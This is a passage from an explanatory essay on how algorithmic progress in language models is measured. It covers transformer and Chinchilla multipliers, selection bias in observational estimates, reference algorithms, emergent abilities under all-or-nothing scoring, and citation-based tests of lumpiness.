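The team also estimated the transformer's compute multiplier at 7.2, with a range of 3.3 to 46. (Gundlach and colleagues attribute a figure of 60 to the study, but that is probably a 61-fold gain in French translation that the team quoted from earlier work.) A 7.2-fold gain is about 20 percent of the total on a logarithmic scale, or nearly two years of progress at the average rate. Epoch AI, where several of the team worked, estimated that the Chinchilla correction was equivalent to another 8 to 16 months of progress.

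Gundlach and colleagues attribute 72 percent of their total gain to the transformer, and much of the difference from the 2024 study by Ho's team comes from the formula. In the 2024 formula, the transformer lowers the loss by a fixed proportion, so its multiplier barely changes with scale, from 6.6 at 10²² FLOPs to 7.2 at 10²⁵. If the transformer's true advantage grows with compute, the formula counts that growth as part of the yearly trend, because training budgets rose over the same years. Versions of the formula with changing exponents predicted held-out models about as well, so the data couldn't show which version was right. Ho's team says its method can't reliably measure single innovations.

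*Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) objects that the formula also treats all laboratories' methods as equally good in any one year. Suppose one laboratory has unusually good methods and stops at a modest amount of data because its model is already the best available. A rival uses ten times as much data and gets the same loss. A statistician who assumes that their methods are equal will conclude that the extra data achieved nothing, and will therefore attribute the improvement from year to year to better methods.

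The formula divides the yearly fall in the logarithm of the loss by β to get *b*, so an estimate of β that is too low makes progress look too fast. Controlled experiments put β at about 0.37, while Ho's team got about 0.04. Whitfill says that, as a first approximation, the lower figure would overstate progress about ninefold, though the two figures could differ for many other reasons. The estimate of progress can also be too low if the laboratories with the most data also have the best methods. In simulations with a true rate of 45 percent a year, the estimate was 93 percent when better methods went with less data and 16.5 percent when they went with more.

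Dividing the whole rate by nine would overcorrect. Compute requirements would then have halved only every six years, and the 22,000-fold gain would shrink to about 3-fold, less than the transformer's gain even in Gundlach's tiny models. But Anson Ho, a lead author of the 2024 study, has since called the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in an article for Epoch AI.

### Choosing a reference algorithm

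Controlled experiments avoid Whitfill's problem because the researchers decide how much compute each method gets, but the experiments still need a reference algorithm. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of transformers that all use the same mixture-of-experts design, with each year's model trained with about four times as much compute as the last. The series improves by about 63 percent a year when compared with LSTMs, but not at all when compared with dense transformers, which run all their parameters on every token. The table assumes, for illustration, that the first model has a multiplier of 100 over the LSTM.

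| Year | Multiplier over LSTMs | Multiplier over dense transformers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 2 |
| 1 | 163 | 2 |
| 2 | 266 | 2 |
| 3 | 433 | 2 |

The right-hand column stays at 2 because Gundlach and colleagues assume that mixture-of-experts halves the compute needed at every scale. The middle column grows because a transformer's loss falls faster with compute than an LSTM's. The ratio of their scaling exponents is 0.093/0.067, or 1.39. If a transformer gets *k* times more compute, an LSTM therefore needs *k*^1.39 times more to match it, and the multiplier grows by a factor of *k*^0.39. The multiplier grows 73 percent a year if the transformer's budget grows 4.1-fold a year, and 48 percent if the LSTM's budget does. The published figure lies between these two rates.

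Comparing the same series with transformers that still followed the Kaplan rule gives a third rate. Above roughly 10²³ FLOPs, the Chinchilla rule's advantage over the Kaplan rule grows with about the square root of compute, so by this comparison the series would become about twice as efficient every year.

The standard way of measuring progress doesn't separate such growth from new ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) explains that researchers usually treat capability as the quality of methods multiplied by compute, and credit better methods with whatever compute doesn't explain. It contrasts this with an extreme case in which capability is

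min(*A*, *T*) × *T*,

where *A* is the quality of methods and *T* is training compute. Suppose *A* is 1,000 throughout, while *T* rises from 10 to 100 to 1,000. Capability rises from 100 to 10,000 to 1,000,000. Dividing by *T* gives 10, 100 and 1,000, which looks like a hundredfold improvement in methods that never changed.

One remedy is to hold compute fixed, as Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) does with an earlier version of Gundlach's estimates. With training compute growing as it actually did, efficiency rose 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025, doubling about every 7 months. At a constant 10¹⁸ FLOPs, it rose 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months. Nearly all of the 155-fold gain came from the switch to transformers, so holding compute fixed makes progress look both slower and lumpier.

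The right reference depends on the purpose. Someone asking what the field would have lost without the transformer should compare current models with LSTMs. A company deciding whether to pay for more research should compare new methods with the ones it already uses, because a high growth rate measured against LSTMs is almost irrelevant to that decision.

### Ratios, logarithms and savings

Gundlach and colleagues reconstruct a total gain of 3,360-fold up to 2023. This is roughly the product of a 352-fold gain from the switch to the transformer (trained by the Kaplan rule), a 3.7-fold gain from the Chinchilla correction and a 2.6-fold gain from all the smaller changes they counted. The 2.6 is roughly their 1.33-fold gain from four tweaks multiplied by a 2-fold gain from mixture-of-experts.

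| Change | Multiplier | Share of the total in logarithms | Part of the total multiplier lost without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 352 | 72% | 99.7% |
| Chinchilla correction | 3.7 | 16% | 73% |
| Smaller changes | 2.6 | 12% | 62% |

The third column divides the logarithm of each multiplier by the logarithm of the total. For the smaller changes, this is ln 2.6/ln 3,360, or 0.96/8.12, which is about 12 percent. The last column shows how much of the total is lost when one multiplier is removed. Without the smaller changes, the total falls from 3,360 to about 1,300, a loss of 62 percent. The last column adds up to well over 100 percent because the gains multiply, so removing just one can eliminate most of the total.

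Both columns are correct. The smaller changes are a minor part of the history in the first column, but the second shows that a company that used none of them would pay $260 million for a training run that now costs $100 million.

One could also count the FLOPs each change saves, but the result would depend on the order of the changes. For example, a model might need 3,386 units of compute with LSTMs and 1 unit with all the changes included.

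| Order of arrival | Transformer's share of the saving | Chinchilla's share | Smaller changes' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, Chinchilla, smaller changes | 99.7% | 0.2% | 0.05% |
| Smaller changes, Chinchilla, transformer | 10% | 28% | 62% |

Measuring absolute savings gives the most credit to whichever improvement comes first, because it reduces the largest total. On a logarithmic scale, a halving counts the same whether it comes early or late. Logarithms also match how developers experience progress when compute budgets grow by a constant factor each year, because equal logarithmic gains then save equal amounts of waiting. At 4.1-fold annual growth, the smaller changes save about 8 months, the Chinchilla correction 11 months, and the transformer a little over four years.

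The logarithmic shares also vary less than the total. In Gundlach's test of the exponent gap, the total ranges from 485 to 35,860. If the other two multipliers stay the same, the transformer's share rises only from 63 to 78 percent over that range.

### Deciding what counts as one advance

A 352-fold gain is the same size as eight successive gains of about 2.1-fold. Counting the transformer as one invention makes the gain look like a single lump, while counting attention, self-attention, parallel training, residual connections and the rest separately might make it look like an ordinary run of improvements. No experiment shows how the 352-fold gain divides among these parts, and several were useful only in combination, so splitting it into eight equal steps is as artificial as treating it as one.

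The same invention can also look like one jump or years of progress depending on how its gains are dated. Crediting the transformer's whole gain to 2017 puts a single jump on the chart. Recording its advantage over the LSTM each year as models grew would show a jump followed by six years of fast, steady progress. If that advantage grew 63 percent a year, it would have multiplied by 19 between 2017 and 2023.

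Someone also had to decide which changes counted as small. Forethought cites two studies in which the advantage of mixture-of-experts grows with compute, reaching 7-fold at 10²² FLOPs in one and 20-fold at 10²⁰ in the other. If the true figure for 2023 was 7 instead of 2, mixture-of-experts would account for about 21 percent of the total on a log scale, more than the Chinchilla correction, and would belong with the large advances. Its advantage over dense transformers would also grow with compute instead of staying at 2-fold.

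In an online discussion of algorithms, one participant whose argument closely resembles Christiano's guessed that, on problems people care about, about 10 percent of progress, measured on a log scale, comes from big jumps and 90 percent from relatively smooth improvement. The participant expected the share from jumps to be lower for problems people care about more. The largest step that still counted as smooth depended on how many people were working on the problem.

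The language-model record doesn't fit that split at first sight. Big jumps account for 72 percent of Gundlach's total if a big jump is anything over 10-fold, 88 percent if the cutoff is 3-fold, and zero percent if it is 1,000-fold. But adjusting the cutoff to the number of researchers is hard, because somebody has to decide who was working on the problem. In 2017 that could mean the few people trying to build translation systems without recurrence, or everyone in machine learning.

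A critic of Christiano's view objected that few people were working on heavier-than-air flight when the Wright brothers succeeded, but many were working on flight in general, including balloons and airships. Progress looks more sudden in a narrow field than in a broad one, because averaging smooths out the jumps in the parts. The critic added that averaging works less well when a few advances matter far more than the rest. Nuclear weapons might be a modest jump in an average over all military technology, but that average would be a poor guide to their importance.

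### All-or-nothing scores

Jumps can also come from the way people score a model's answers. Researchers call an ability emergent if small models lack it and larger ones have it, especially if it appears suddenly at a size nobody predicted. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that most such jumps come from scores that give no credit for partly correct answers.

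An answer of *L* tokens is perfect only if every token is right, so the chance of a perfect answer is about *p*^*L*, where *p* is the chance of getting each token right. This can also be written as e^(−*L* × loss), where the loss is measured per token. The table shows an invented series of models on a task with five-token answers, in which the per-token loss halves from each model to the next.

| Loss per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Perfect answers |
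|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 4.0 | 0.03% |
| 0.8 | 2.8 | 2% |
| 0.4 | 1.6 | 14% |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 37% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 61% |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily from the start, but by the stricter score, the first two models look useless and the last three improve rapidly. On a 50-question test, the second model would probably get one right and the first none, which is too few to show that the second was about 60 times better.

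Schaeffer's team tested this on OpenAI's GPT-3 family, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Accuracy on the longer answers jumped as the models got larger. When the team scored the same answers by how many tokens would have to change to make them correct, the improvement was gradual. Adding more test questions also showed that the smallest models did better than chance. More than 92 percent of the emergent abilities on an existing list from the BIG-bench collection appeared under two scores, one requiring an exact match and the other giving full credit or none on multiple-choice questions. That figure would mean less if most BIG-bench tasks used those scores anyway. But the team also found a group of tasks on which the performance of Google's LaMDA models seemed to jump, and the jumps disappeared under a score based on probabilities.

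Other work suggests that scoring isn't the whole explanation. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models and tested them on twelve sets of tasks. On eight of these, performance improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, which were broad exams and mathematics problems in English and Chinese, models of every size did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2. On the two exams, the same threshold appeared in a continuous score, the probability the models gave to the right answer. Another continuous score did improve while the loss was still above 2.2, but Du's team argues that this score can improve without the model getting better at the task. Performance rose gradually once the loss fell below the threshold, so the record shows a change in slope more than a sudden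 jump.

In some cases a jump depends on chance. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared training runs that differed only in their random starting points. The results fell into two clusters, good and bad, even on a continuous score. Suppose 10 percent of runs succeed at the smallest model size, 30 percent at the next and 60 percent at the largest. The average over many runs rises smoothly, but a company that trains one model at each size will see a sudden jump.

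*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, also describes a study of several thousand public models that found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks. However, the study pooled models with different designs and training data, which could smooth out a sharp change if each kind of model changed at a different size. A more recent survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), concludes that the choice of score explains some reported jumps but not all, since researchers have also seen sharp changes in continuous scores and within single training runs. This conclusion best fits the evidence, but a jump on a single all-or-nothing test still doesn't reliably indicate a large underlying advance.

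The jump can still matter. *Lumpiness*, an unofficial wiki page on Hanson's term, distinguishes two ways many small insights can add up. Each may make a system slightly better, or most may do almost nothing until one takes the system past a threshold. Suppose an AI system does a task for $10 that a person does for $5, and each improvement cuts the system's cost by 10 percent. After six improvements it costs $5.31, and after seven it costs $4.78. Employers may switch all at once after the seventh, although it was no larger than the other six. Hanson could then be right that insights are small while Yudkowsky is right that their effect on the world is sudden.

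### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts, which compiled the record of chess ratings, measures a jump in years of progress at the previous rate, so that it can compare fields that use different units. A gain of 200 Elo points was one year's progress in Go before AlphaGo, but nearly four years' progress in chess.

The number of years of progress a gain represents depends heavily on the earlier trend. At Ho's average rate of 2.8-fold a year, the transformer's 77-fold gain at 2017 budgets equals about four years of progress. But that average includes the transformer itself. If efficiency had been growing by only 30 percent a year before 2017 (an invented figure), the same gain would equal about 17 years.

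How large a jump looks also depends on whether one extends the earlier trend as a straight line or as an exponential. Suppose a score has doubled every year and reached 1,024, and the next system scores 8,192. That increase is three doublings, or three years of progress on the exponential trend, but it would take 14 years at last year's pace of 512 points a year.

The level of performance can matter even more. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), Erdil and Besiroglu estimated how fast the compute needed for image recognition fell at different levels of accuracy. The halving time was 7.7 months for 60 percent accuracy and 0.67 months for 88 percent, which implies yearly gains of about threefold and 250,000-fold. The second gain shouldn't be taken literally, because only the newest models could reach 88 percent, so the trend covers a short period and very few models.

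Finally, the size of a jump depends on whether the record includes what came just before it. AI Impacts has observed that many famous advances follow lesser-known but notable ones. A record that goes straight from plain networks to the residual networks of December 2015 has a larger jump than one that includes Highway Networks in between.

### Citations and disruption indices

Hanson proposed a test that counts citations, which avoids having to choose a performance measure. Bigger advances tend to attract more citations, so if AI research is unusually lumpy, a few papers should collect an unusually large share of them. Hanson pointed to research on most scientific disciplines that divided each paper's citations by the average for its field and year. The resulting distribution was nearly the same across disciplines and roughly lognormal, meaning that the logarithms of the counts follow a bell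 curve. He predicted that citations in recent machine learning would be distributed much as they are in other fields.

If the logarithms of citation counts in a field have a standard deviation of 1, the top 1 percent of papers receive about 9 percent of all citations. If the standard deviation is 1.5, they receive about 20 percent. The test would look for a difference of this kind between machine learning and other fields, and a clear one would count against Hanson. The finding he cited supports his prediction only indirectly, because it concerns disciplines in general and not recent machine learning.

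Even a direct result would be hard to interpret. Hanson acknowledged that a paper's citations might depend on its rank within its field and not on the size of its contribution. Every field would then have the same citation curve, whether it had one enormous discovery or only small ones. He thought this unlikely, but research on citations finds that papers attract new ones partly because they already have many, which could make two nearly equal contributions look very unequal. According to the wiki page on lumpiness, citations are very uneven in every field, so AI might be lumpy enough for one team to get far ahead without being lumpier than other research.

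Citations can give a misleading picture of advances in AI. The 2015 paper on residual networks became one of the most cited in science, although Highway Networks had come first. Methods that companies keep secret receive no citations, and much of the gain from better data came from work that may never have produced a paper.

Disruption indices use citations differently, to judge whether a paper replaced earlier work or built on it. The usual index is

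(*n*₁ − *n*₂)/(*n*₁ + *n*₂ + *n*₃),

where *n*₁ is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, *n*₂ is the number that cite both, and *n*₃ is the number that cite only its references. A score of 1 means that later researchers ignored everything the paper had built on. A score of −1 means that they always cited it together with earlier work.

The index depends on which papers the authors cite. Suppose 60 later papers cite only the new paper, 30 also cite its one important precursor and 10 cite only the precursor. The score is 0.3. If the authors had left the precursor out of their references, all 90 papers that cite the new one would count as citing none of its references, and the score would be 1. The transformer paper didn't cite Schmidhuber's work on fast weights, for example, so later papers that cite both don't lower its score for that reason. Long reference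 lists tend to lower the score, because they make it more likely that a later paper will share at least one reference. The index therefore measures citation habits as well as novelty, but not how much compute an idea saved.

### Three readings of the language-model record

Gundlach and colleagues read the record as "punctuated", with long periods of small refinements between rare changes of architecture. They also think measured progress may have looked so smooth more because compute grew steadily than because new ideas arrived steadily. If so, progress in methods could slow sharply once compute budgets stop growing. The experiments support the punctuated reading for LSTMs and transformers, but two large changes, one of which corrected an earlier mistake, are too few to establish a general pattern.

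In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes goes further and calls the 8-month halving time mostly an artifact of gains that grow with compute. He concludes that researchers quickly get close to the best efficiency possible for a given approach, and that large gains come from changing the approach. He is interested in a future kind of AI that would replace language models. He expects it to improve suddenly, so he sees a shortage of small improvements as a reason to expect a large jump.

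Byrnes was puzzled that an earlier version of Gundlach's study seemed to explain the whole 22,000-fold gain while leaving out methods he considered important, such as ones for handling long texts. The newer total of 3,360-fold falls short of that gain by a factor of 6.5. The omitted methods could explain part of the gap, as could better data or errors in either estimate.

Anson Ho puts more weight on data. His best guess is that software, which for him includes data and later stages of training, improves about 10-fold a year, with a range of 2 to 50. At that rate, software would have improved about a million-fold in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which he finds too large a gain to explain by differences in their algorithms. He thinks that better data and scale-dependent gains were both important, but he isn't sure that either can account for a gain of that size.

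One of his examples is DistilBERT, a small model trained to imitate a larger one called BERT. It kept 97 percent of BERT's performance and took 3 percent of the training compute, but that 3 percent doesn't include the compute used to train BERT first. Imitation greatly reduces the compute needed to reach a known level of performance, which raises measured efficiency without necessarily advancing the best models.

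These readings disagree more about what else to count than about the transformer. Gundlach and colleagues measure loss on a fixed collection of text, which excludes most of the gains from better data. Byrnes counts those gains separately. Ho includes them because he measures what the models can do. He also points out that capabilities improved over a recent year in which training compute hardly grew. Scale-dependent gains can't explain that, because they increase only when compute does. Ho thinks better data is the likelier explanation.
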